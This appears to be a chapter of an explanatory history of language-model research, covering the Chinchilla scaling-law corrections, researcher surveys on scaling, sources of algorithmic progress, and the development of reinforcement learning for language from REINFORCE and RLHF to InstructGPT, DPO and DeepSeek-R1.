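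The earlier advice went wrong partly because of the learning rate, the step size in gradient descent. Developers normally lower it during training, and a model does best when the rate reaches its lowest point just as training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and measured some results partway through, when the rate was still high. This made short training runs look worse than they needed to be, which distorted the trade-off between size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had tested different schedules and found that they hardly mattered, but only for models trained until the loss levelled off, and their advice was to stop well before that point. Most of their models were also small, many below 100 million parameters, and later researchers traced part of the error to parameters that Kaplan and colleagues had left out of their count.

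Within two years, the standard way to scale changed from growing mainly the model to growing the model and data in equal proportion. Researchers still believed in scaling, which had itself once been a minority view.

### The re-estimated constants

Hoffmann and colleagues analysed their experiments in three ways, and the formula was the odd one out. To see why, consider how to divide a fixed budget. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so making the model 1% larger costs as much as adding 1% more data. At the best division, both must reduce the loss equally, which happens when

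a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

For Chinchilla, the constants above give 0.029 on the left side and 0.041 on the right, so by the formula, Chinchilla needed more data, about 70 tokens per parameter. It was trained on 20, which is roughly the number the other two analyses supported.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the original fitting program, which had stopped too early. They recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, then repeated the fit. One of Chinchilla's lead authors confirmed the early stop. The original fit's margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs, when there had been fewer than 500. Rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the printed formula worse by inflating the data penalty by about 13%. The new estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01,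 a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. With these, the formula gives a loss of 2.000 for Gopher and 1.974 for Chinchilla, and both sides of the condition come to about 0.028 for Chinchilla. Correcting the constants did not change the advice to train smaller models on more data.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) re-examined that advice and again found it sound. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula describes the original experiments well but predicts the loss of much larger runs poorly, with errors that grow with the gap in compute. Developers also have a good reason to depart from 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio minimises the loss for a given training budget but ignores the cost of using the model afterwards (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026), so a company that expects heavy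 use will train a smaller model for much longer.

### What language researchers believed in 2022

Two months after the Chinchilla paper, Michael and colleagues began asking specialists in natural language processing (NLP) about scale. From May to June 2022, 480 people completed their NLP Community Metasurvey. The published results cover the 327 who had written at least two papers for the field's main venues in the previous three years.

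Only 17% of respondents agreed with the very strong statement that scaled-up versions of established techniques, given the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. Respondents had predicted, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would agree, the largest gap between prediction and reality in the survey. More than 72% agreed that the field focused too much on scaling up models, compared with a predicted 58%.

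The alternatives had considerable support. Half of the respondents thought some important problems would require explicit representations of linguistic structure, and 51% thought some would require strong assumptions designed by experts. Sixty-one percent thought at least one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 would probably take clear inspiration from linguistics or cognitive science. A third expected the most influential advances of the next decade to come from better problem formulation and task design, which was the most popular answer. Yet 57% agreed that recent large-scale models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most of what people can.

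Researchers who gave these answers may still have thought scaling was useful. Someone could expect larger models to keep improving for decades and still deny that they would solve practically everything. Those who said there was "too much focus" were judging priorities, and they were also more likely to say that private firms had too much influence on the field.

The sample was also small and uneven, covering about 5% of the 6,323 researchers who qualified. Of the respondents, 58% were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's professional association, and only 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26%. Academics made up 73%, and 37% had heard of the survey through Twitter. The predictions were rough because respondents chose among five ranges, each 20 points wide. Correcting for these problems would be unlikely to turn 17% into a majority, but the exact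 figures deserve little weight.

By then GPT-3 was two years old, and several companies had built models of similar or greater size. Scaling had become standard in the laboratories that built the leading models, but most surveyed researchers thought it received too much attention. Anyone who had used a vote of the field to predict the next leading systems would probably have expected them to rely less on scale.

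### Why small experiments mislead

Most academics could not train large models, and this might have affected their judgement for a technical reason. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) examined where gains in training efficiency had come from. It measured an improvement by how much more compute the old method needs to match the new one.

They compared the transformer with the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a design that reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared, they put the advantage at about 77 times. This is an exception to the finding of Hestness and colleagues that better designs leave the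 slope of the curve unchanged. An advantage measured on a small model stays the same on a large one only if the two curves have the same slope. When the slopes differ, the advantage grows with compute, so a small test will understate it.

Most of the other changes Gundlach and colleagues tested, such as different activation functions and ways of encoding a token's position, each saved less than half of the compute. Together these changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of ten, and their benefit did not appear to depend on scale. An earlier estimate of the total efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 was 22,000-fold. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain at 2023 compute budgets. Two changes whose benefit grows with compute, the move to transformers and the move from Kaplan's division of the compute budget to Chinchilla's, produced 88% of that gain on a logarithmic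 scale.

Like the RL recipes whose curves cross, a new design could perform worse than existing ones in every test a university can run, yet perform better at the scale of a leading laboratory. A limit on compute would make such designs harder to discover as well as harder to use.

The direction of the finding is more certain than its size. The large factors are extrapolated from experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the results are sensitive to small errors in the slope. Researchers have also tuned LSTMs less thoroughly than transformers, so better tuning could remove part of the LSTM's disadvantage. Gundlach and colleagues point to a similar case. Researchers long thought that plain gradient descent was inherently worse than the optimiser Adam for training transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

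Better data may account for much of the remainder. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress might be improvement in data quality. Patel and Han tested this in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published in September 2026. They trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. The newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and the newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

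The result resembles Banko and Brill's, but their warning about small tests applies to it too. The largest compute budget was less than one fifty-thousandth of Gopher's, and an improvement that grows with compute would be hardest to see at such small budgets. Patel and Han acknowledge this, and add that research on model design probably contributed most by making very large training runs possible, keeping them stable and within the chips' memory.

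### Doubts about pretraining from late 2024

In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that new models at leading laboratories had improved less than their developers had hoped. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to the reports by saying that there was no wall. Ilya Sutskever, one of the winners of the 2012 ImageNet competition and a former chief scientist of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off. A month later, at the NeurIPS conference, he said that pretraining as people knew it would end, because compute was growing but the supply of internet data was not.

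The argument mixed two claims, that the returns from scaling were shrinking and that the data were running out. Scaling laws predict shrinking returns. With the re-estimated constants, Chinchilla's two penalties add up to 0.157, and each tenfold increase in compute, divided optimally between model size and data, removes about a third of the remaining penalty. The first increase would therefore lower the loss by 0.053 and the second by 0.035. A disappointing model is weak evidence that the laws have failed unless its loss is higher than they predicted, and the laboratories did not publish the figures needed to check this. But customers pay for a model's abilities rather than its low loss, so a developer may reasonably stop scaling pretraining even while the laws still hold.

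Data is a more fundamental limit. Hoffmann and colleagues projected that a model with one trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of compute, and one with ten trillion would need about 216 trillion. The supply of good human text grows far more slowly than that.

For its 2025 report on the future of AI research, a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people, about two thirds of them academics. Asked whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, 76% called it unlikely or very unlikely. As in 2022, the statement was much stronger than a claim that scaling would keep helping, and it did not set a date. What counted as a "current approach" was also changing, since reasoning models had only just appeared. The NLP survey had sampled a different population, so the two figures cannot be compared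 to tell whether opinion had shifted.

### The dispute in late 2026

Pretraining has continued to grow. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 110 times as many tokens as GPT-3 and has about nine times as many parameters. According to Patel and Han, the leading models now train on up to 100 times as much data as Chinchilla's ratio would suggest, to reduce the compute needed to run them. Laboratories also use compute for reinforcement learning, which Patel and Han credit with many of the gains of the previous two years. The predictions of a general halt have therefore been wrong so far, but the narrower prediction that pretraining would stop being the main source of progress has been more accurate.

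Sceptics have adjusted their case accordingly. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports that Sutskever called 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and expected another age of research from 2026. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that scaling RL leads to general ability. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points to companies that build practice environments to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or a spreadsheet, and argues that a system that learned as people do would pick these up on the job. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), he adds that models may not have become much better at learning from few examples, and that developers may mainly have given them wider and better data.

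This objection is compatible with rapid progress, as long as developers can keep producing the data. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers the case where AI needs millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not prevent it. Patel and Han are less sure about text. Many of the improvements they measured came from better filtering of the same collection of web pages, and there is a limit to how much filtering can help. They did not test whether synthetic data (text that models write for training) can make up for that limit, and the answer matters a great deal for how long pretraining can keep improving.

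Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* accepts, for the sake of argument, the sceptics' view that language models cannot become AGI and that a discovery as important as the transformer has to come first. Under a rule of thumb called Lindy's law, something that has lasted T years has a probability of T/(T + t) of lasting another t years. The transformer was nine years old at the time of writing, which gives a 25% chance of a successor within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The estimate depends heavily on treating the transformer as the most recent discovery of its kind, and a single interval is weak evidence for any rate.

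About five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, and developers spent most of that time scaling up. A laboratory that found a better method today would already have the chips, so it could train a very large model almost at once. Safety researchers would then have much less time to adapt to it than they had with the transformer.

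## Reinforcement learning for language, doubted and then used for human feedback, 2015–2022

The large pretrained models produced by scaling also improved the prospects of reinforcement learning (RL) for language. Between 2015 and 2019, researchers used RL to refine translation and summarisation systems, but the gains were small, and some suspected that the reward had little to do with them. By 2022, OpenAI was using a closely related method to turn GPT-3 into a model whose answers people strongly preferred to GPT-3's.

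### The policy gradient for text

Most RL methods for text descend from REINFORCE, a policy gradient algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992. In RL, a policy is whatever chooses the actions. Here the policy is the language model, and each action is the choice of a token. One training step works like this:

1. The program gives the model a prompt and samples an answer y, token by token, from the model's probabilities.
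2. A scoring rule gives the whole answer a reward r.
3. The program compares r with a baseline b, which is roughly the average reward.
4. If r is above b, the program raises the probability of every token in the answer. If r is below b, it lowers them all.

As a formula, the step is

θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log P(y)

where P(y) is the probability that the model gives to the whole answer. Apart from the factor (r − b), this is the update that supervised fine-tuning would make if y were a model answer written by an expert. The scoring rule needs no gradient of its own, so it can be anything that yields a number, including a person's opinion.

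Reinforcement learning is difficult for language because there are so many possible answers. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸⁰ sequences of 20 words, nearly all of them nonsense. A model with random weights would almost never receive a reward, so training would have little to reinforce. Even when an answer scores well, the single score covers all 20 words, so the update strengthens words that lowered the score along with those that raised it. Averaging over many samples reduces this noise but takes more computing time.

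How bad the problem is depends on the model at the start of RL. Suppose that only one 20-token answer is right, and that the model gives each correct token the same probability p. The chance of sampling the whole answer is then p²⁰:

| Probability per token | Chance of the whole answer | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | about a million |
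| 0.0001 (random start) | 1 in 10⁸⁰ | 10⁸⁰ |

In 64 attempts, a model at 0.9 finds the answer about eight times, while a model at 0.5 almost certainly never finds it. Real tasks are easier, because many answers are acceptable and some scoring rules give partial credit. Even so, a moderate improvement in next-token prediction can make a practically impossible RL problem easy.

### Early trials in summarisation and translation

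In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues gave two reasons to try RL despite these difficulties. Training only on correct text gives a model no practice at recovering from its own mistakes, and it grades one word at a time, while users care about the whole sentence.

Researchers at Facebook could not get plain REINFORCE to converge from a random start in a reasonable time. Their method, MIXER, began with a model already trained to predict the next word. It first applied RL only to the last two or three words of each sentence, then extended it in stages towards the beginning. The reward was an automatic score. Translations and captions were scored with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences match a human reference, and summaries with ROUGE, a similar measure. The researchers compared MIXER with ordinary training and with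 an earlier method that feeds the model some of its own words during training but uses no RL.

| Task | Ordinary training | Own words, no RL | MIXER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines for news articles (ROUGE) | 13.01 | 12.18 | 16.22 |
| German–English translation (BLEU) | 17.74 | 20.12 | 20.73 |
| Image captions (BLEU) | 27.8 | 28.16 | 29.16 |

MIXER had the best score on every task, but in translation the method without RL achieved four fifths of the gain. The improvements were also specific to the metric used in training. A headline-generation model trained to maximise ROUGE scored 5.80 on BLEU, compared with 8.16 for the model without RL.

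A year later Google tested RL on a much larger system, described in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). The company trained a network on 36 million English–French sentence pairs, which took six days on 96 GPUs, and then refined it for about three days with RL on a variant of BLEU. The BLEU score rose from 38.95 to 39.92. On English–German, with five million pairs, it fell from 24.67 to 24.60.

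Part of the French gain overlapped with the gain from another improvement that took much less compute. Google's researchers had also adjusted how the system ranks candidate translations during its search, for instance by penalising those that skip part of the source. On development data, RL added 1.7 points without this adjustment and only 0.8 with it.

They then asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 to 6. With eight models combined, RL raised BLEU from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating fell from 4.46 to 4.44. The researchers offered three possible reasons: the sample was small, the BLEU gain was too slight for people to notice, or BLEU did not match what people value. Because of this doubt, they left RL out of their experiments on Google's production data.

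### LeCun's cake

At the NIPS conference in December 2016, Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, gave the best-known summary of RL's standing. According to Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0*, he compared intelligence to a cake in which unsupervised learning (learning from unlabelled data) was the bulk, supervised learning was the icing, and reinforcement learning was "the cherry on the cake".

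LeCun was comparing how much information each kind of training provides, though people often repeat the line as an insult to RL. In slides from the following month, LeCun (2017) estimated millions of bits per example for predicting any part of the input from the rest, 10 to 10,000 bits for supervised labels, and "a few bits for some samples" for RL. He added that he did not mean this as a jab at RL, which his own laboratory used, but he did think its use was narrow. Piekniewski (2016), in *Yann LeCun lecture at CMU, 11.2016, a few comments*, recorded him arguing that rare rewards give such a weak signal that RL was practical only in games, where a computer can generate all the data needed.

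LeCun's ordering fits how OpenAI later trained InstructGPT, with a very large amount of prediction first and a little RL at the end. His comparison did not show how much a few well-chosen bits could change a model that had already learned from millions.

### Gains from a reward that carried no information

The most detailed technical criticism was *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019), by Choshen, Fox and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They refined a German–English translation system with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for every output, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72.

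Their explanation was that RL had sharpened the model's probabilities, moving weight to tokens that were already likely. The mathematics of the policy gradient shows how this can happen. A language model computes a raw score for each token and turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has probability pᵢ and reward rᵢ, and R is the average reward, the average change in its raw score is proportional to

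pᵢ (rᵢ − R)

In an invented example, the model's first choice has probability 0.6 and reward 1, the right token has probability 0.01 and reward 2, and all other tokens have reward 0. The average reward is 0.62. Training pushes each token up by its probability times the amount its reward exceeds the average, which is 0.6 × 0.38 = 0.228 for the first choice and 0.01 × 1.38 = 0.014 for the right token. The first choice is therefore strengthened about 16 times as much as the right token, because the model samples it much more often. The right token would eventually become the most likely, but only after a very long time.

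When every reward is the same, the formula's updates average to zero. But without a baseline, each update raises the probability of whichever token the system sampled, usually the one that was already most likely. Over a very long run, rare samples of other tokens would cancel this out, but each context appears only a few times in translation training. When Choshen and colleagues subtracted a baseline that brought the average reward to zero, the system stopped improving.

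They also simulated single-token choices with a realistic vocabulary of 30,715 tokens. Within 100,000 steps, REINFORCE made the right token the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability had barely risen after a million steps. In their real system, when the first choice was wrong, the right token ranked fourth or lower about half the time. They concluded that RL was likely to help only where the model was already nearly correct.

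The constant-reward test is strong evidence about that system, but the gain in question was only 0.4 points on one language pair, and other RL set-ups had gained more. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) tested whether sharpening explained the gains by making the probabilities more or less sharp during training. BLEU gains did not depend on how much the probabilities sharpened, and one way of rescaling the reward raised BLEU with no extra sharpening. RL's contribution to translation could be modest even with learned measures of quality in place of BLEU. In a small comparison in *Aligning Neural Machine Translation Models* (2023), a system trained with RL did slightly better than one trained without it on the same filtered data.

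### PPO and learning from comparisons

Two pieces of work from 2017, neither of them about language, supplied most of the later method. One was proximal policy optimization (PPO). REINFORCE uses each batch of samples for one update and then discards it. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed an objective that allows several rounds of updates on the same batch. The danger of reusing samples is that the model moves too far from the version that produced them. PPO limits this by maximising the average of

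min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

Here ρ is the action's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the program sampled it, and A is how much better than expected the action turned out. The clip function keeps ρ within ε of 1. With the common setting ε = 0.2, the objective stops increasing once a good action is 20% more likely than when it was sampled.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on simulated robots and Atari games. NIPS reportedly rejected their paper in 2017. The conference did not publish reviews of rejected papers, so the rejection is poor evidence of what the field thought of the method. PPO spread anyway, through the preprint and OpenAI's public code.

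The same conference accepted *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games. People chose between pairs of clips of the agents' behaviour, and a reward model trained on those choices provided the agents' reward. One reviewer noted the lack of theory and guarantees but recommended acceptance because the problem mattered and the experiments were sound.

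### The first language models trained on human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought these pieces together at OpenAI, two months after the critique by Choshen and colleagues. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Paid raters, known as labellers, saw four continuations of a text and picked the best. The reward model, itself built from GPT-2, learned to give the chosen option a high probability under

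P(option b is best) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂) + e^(r₃) + e^(r₄))

With only two options, this is the same as the formula for RLHF comparisons given earlier. PPO then trained the language model on the reward minus the KL penalty for drifting from the original model. For a single answer, this comes to

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) )

In this formula, π(y|x) is the probability that the new model gives answer y to prompt x, and ρ(y|x) is the original model's probability. With β = 0.1, an answer that the new model is 100 times as likely to give as the original model loses 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46. This is substantial because the researchers had scaled the rewards to a standard deviation of 1.

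Ziegler and colleagues also give the best possible policy under this penalty:

π(y|x) is proportional to ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

The ideal result is thus the original model with its answers reweighted. If two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.5 higher, it ends up about 150 times as likely when β is 0.1. An answer that the original model would never write keeps a probability of zero. This training mostly shifts probability among answers the model can already write, so it avoids much of the search problem that made RL for text look hopeless.

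The method worked for style with little data. With a model trained on 5,000 human comparisons, labellers preferred its cheerful continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. They preferred them 77% of the time to those of a model trained by the same RL method with an automatic classifier of positive reviews as the reward. The second result is evidence that the content of the reward mattered, which the constant-reward experiment had put in doubt.

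Summarisation went less well. After training on 60,000 comparisons, the model mostly copied. Whole sentences from the source made up 71% of the sentences in its summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in its summaries of news articles. Labellers preferred its Reddit summaries to those written by people 96% of the time, but they preferred the first three sentences of the post to its summaries 55% of the time. Ziegler and colleagues had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are quick to check. Copying did make the summaries more accurate. Of 30 Reddit summaries, 26 contained only supported statements, compared with 8 of 30 from a model trained on human summaries. The RL had worked, and the copying revealed a fault in how people were giving the reward.

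### Better summaries from better feedback

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) corrected that fault. They collected comparisons in large batches between training runs, trained the labellers carefully and answered their questions in a chat room. Labellers then agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than the researchers agreed with each other. The final dataset held 64,832 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts.

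A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on this feedback, wrote summaries that people preferred to the original posters' 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%. Some of the advantage came from the RL models' longer summaries, but after a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter RL model about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles almost as well as one trained on news summaries, although its feedback had come entirely from Reddit.

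Stiennon and colleagues could also test Google's suspicion about automatic scores. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from models without RL, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the feedback-trained model. Selecting summaries by ROUGE score also made quality peak earlier and at a much lower level than selecting them with the reward model. In summarisation, then, a good part of the earlier disappointment with RL came from the choice of reward.

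When Stiennon and colleagues weakened the penalty for drifting from the supervised model, summaries at first improved, then got worse while the predicted reward kept rising. Eventually the reward model gave higher scores to summaries that people disliked. The method was also expensive, requiring about 320 GPU-days of reinforcement learning for the larger model and thousands of hours of labelling. The team could not afford to put the same effort into high-quality human summaries for the models trained to imitate them, so the experiment does not establish that comparisons were the better use of the money.

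### InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method from single tasks to almost anything that customers asked of GPT-3. With about 40 contractors, OpenAI trained a family of models called InstructGPT in three stages:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 such examples.
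2. For 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the models' answers. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from these pairs.
3. PPO trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model's score and a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned version.

Contractors preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT (1.3 billion parameters) to those from the original GPT-3 (175 billion). When the models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 was given a carefully designed prompt with examples. Much of this improvement came from the first stage, fine-tuning. To isolate the contribution of RL, InstructGPT can be compared with the model that had only been fine-tuned, which it beat about 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar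 preferences.

RL initially made the models worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues reversed most of the decline by mixing ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, which worked better than a stronger drift penalty. On tasks that supplied all the necessary information, InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%). But it hedged too much, and the researchers suspected this was because the labelling instructions favoured humility. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, and they were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, so the results describe the preferences of a particular group.

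This training took little computing power. Pretraining GPT-3 had used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, while fine-tuning the largest model used 4.9 and its RL used 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure. The human feedback was also small. A strict ranking of nine answers carries about 18 bits of information, so the 33,000 rankings contained at most about 600,000 bits, or 75 kilobytes. LeCun was right that RL supplies few bits, but they were enough here because the model could already write good answers and only had to be trained to produce the kind people wanted.

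### How well the doubts held up

Choshen and colleagues themselves described RL as a frequent choice in text generation. The doubts came from people who had tried it, and most were sound for the models and rewards they used. Google's researchers, for example, had good reason to drop an RL step that took three days and did not improve human ratings.

Choshen and colleagues mainly concluded that RL helps when the starting model is nearly right. This also fits what happened next, because large pretrained models met that condition for many tasks. But they were wrong to expect similar weaknesses in other kinds of text generation, as the GPT-2 experiments on style showed within two months. They also looked to better exploration as a remedy, meaning better ways to find rare good answers, while OpenAI's success owed more to starting models that seldom needed to find such answers.

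Between 2016 and 2022, researchers started from far larger models, replaced BLEU with human preferences as the reward, added the drift penalty, and replaced simpler algorithms with PPO. No experiment of the period separated the effects of all four changes, so it is harder to judge how much each contributed. The ROUGE comparison isolates the effect of the reward, and Ranzato and colleagues' failure from a random start is evidence that pretraining mattered.

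ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made RLHF a standard part of training. Interconnects' *An unexpected RL Renaissance* describes RLHF as necessary but not sufficient for ChatGPT, and raises the question of why the field then overlooked RL as a way to teach reasoning. Experiments up to 2022 gave little reason to expect this to work. They had shown that RL could make a model favour its better answers, which is easier than getting it to solve problems it usually fails.

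## Reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2023–2026

ChatGPT made RLHF standard, but it remained awkward to run. Developers had to train a separate reward model, generate new answers throughout training and tune an algorithm that was often unstable. In 2023 a simpler method appeared, and many developers dropped RL from this stage of training. By early 2025 RL had returned in a larger role, teaching models to reason.

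### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to learn from human comparisons without a separate reward model or an RL loop. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from the formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the original model's answers are reweighted by their rewards. Rearranging that formula gives the reward of an answer in terms of probabilities:

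r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

As before, π is the new model, ρ is the original model and β sets the strength of the drift penalty. Z(x) is the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing it would mean summing over every possible answer, but it is the same for all answers to one prompt, so it cancels when two answers are compared:

P(A beats B) = σ( β log( π(A|x) / ρ(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / ρ(B|x) ) )

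Training adjusts the language model until these probabilities fit the choices people made. It raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with the largest corrections where the model has the order most wrong. At the start the two models are identical, so the formula gives 50%. If β is 0.1 and the new model has become ten times as likely to give answer A and a tenth as likely to give B, the formula gives 61%.

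GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries of Reddit posts better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People who compared DPO's summaries with PPO's preferred DPO's 58% of the time. The evidence was modest because the models had at most 6 billion parameters. In the dialogue experiment, the public PPO model that Rafailov and colleagues tried did no better than a base model, so they had no good PPO result to compare with DPO's.

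Direct preference optimization (DPO) was easy to run, and by 2024 methods like it were a standard part of language model training. DPO needs relatively little compute because it learns from a fixed set of answers and generates none during training. For the same reason, it cannot discover a solution missing from that set. This limitation is a serious problem for hard mathematics, though it matters little for tone or helpfulness.

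### Step scores and tree search

Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its steps, had already improved performance in mathematics. Much of the interest in 2022 and 2023 was in scoring each step of a solution and searching through many possible steps.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared feedback on each step with feedback on the final answer alone, using primary-school word problems and a model with 70 billion parameters. In the version based on final answers, the model saw five worked examples and wrote 96 solutions to each training problem. The researchers fine-tuned it on the solutions that reached the right answer, then repeated the process. This training cut the model's error rate from 41.5% to 23.5% when it answered by majority vote over 96 attempts, compared with 22.3%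 after training on human-written solutions.

The two methods differed more in the reasoning they produced. When the final answer was correct, 19.8% of solutions from the model trained on final answers contained a faulty step, compared with 11.4% from the model trained on human solutions. These figures are rough because the human raters often disagreed. Uesato and colleagues concluded that sound reasoning required feedback on steps, or a reward model that imitated such feedback. This was sensible for anyone who needed reliable explanations, such as a teacher, but the experiment also gave early evidence that checking only final answers could teach a model to solve problems.

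In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI made the best-known case for scoring each step of a solution. They collected 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions and used them to train a process reward model. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. When it was used to choose the best of many solutions to each problem, its choice was correct for 78.2% of 500 competition problems from the MATH benchmark. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 attempts at each question, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

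Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use RL to improve the model that wrote the solutions, so their result showed that step scores were good for choosing among answers but left open whether they made a good training reward. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) tested both uses, with automatic labels in place of human ones. RL on step scores raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%. Using the scores to choose among the trained model's answers then raised accuracy to 43.5%, a larger gain than RL had given.

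Tree search looked even more impressive on suitable tasks. *Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-4 on a game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. A program asked GPT-4 to propose next steps and rate whether the remaining numbers could still reach 24, then kept the five best partial solutions at each stage. This method solved 74% of games, compared with 4% for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting. Even with 100 ordinary attempts at each game, GPT-4 solved only 49%. But few real problems resemble this game, which lasts only three steps and has hopeless positions that are fairly easy to recognize.

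A later system, rStar-Math, combined step scores with tree search. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that rStar-Math used them to generate training data over four rounds, and that a model with 7 billion parameters reached 90.0% on MATH. Both methods could therefore work, at least in mathematics and with a small model.

### How o1 changed opinion

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first widely known reasoning model. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think before answering. In DeepSeek's later comparison, o1 solved 79.2% of the 2024 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, while GPT-4o solved 9.3%.

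OpenAI said it trained o1 with large-scale RL on the chain of thought, but it did not publish the reward or the algorithm. *o1 a technical primer* inferred from the announcement that o1 used no explicit search and had learned to explore alternatives within a single chain of thought. Outsiders could not confirm this, so in late 2024 a researcher could reasonably believe that o1 relied on scoring individual reasoning steps or on tree search, and that RL on final answers would not be enough.

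### The recipe for DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave outsiders a method they could copy. Its experimental model, R1-Zero, learned to reason without any supervised fine-tuning:

1. The researchers started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters.
2. A short template told the model to write its reasoning first and its answer afterwards.
3. At each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. An answer could run to 32,768 tokens, and later to 65,536.
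4. A program gave a reward for a correct result, such as the right number or code that passed its tests. It gave an equally weighted reward for following the template.
5. An RL algorithm called GRPO updated the model. The researchers repeated this for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million answers.

On the 2024 AIME, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised it to 86.7%. During training, the answers grew much longer, and the model increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, although training did not directly reward either habit. The run took 512 GPUs about 198 hours, which DeepSeek-AI valued at $202,000. The cost was this low only because the company had already paid for pretraining.

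R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. Training for the finished model, R1, added supervised examples and a reward for keeping to one language. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 math competition.

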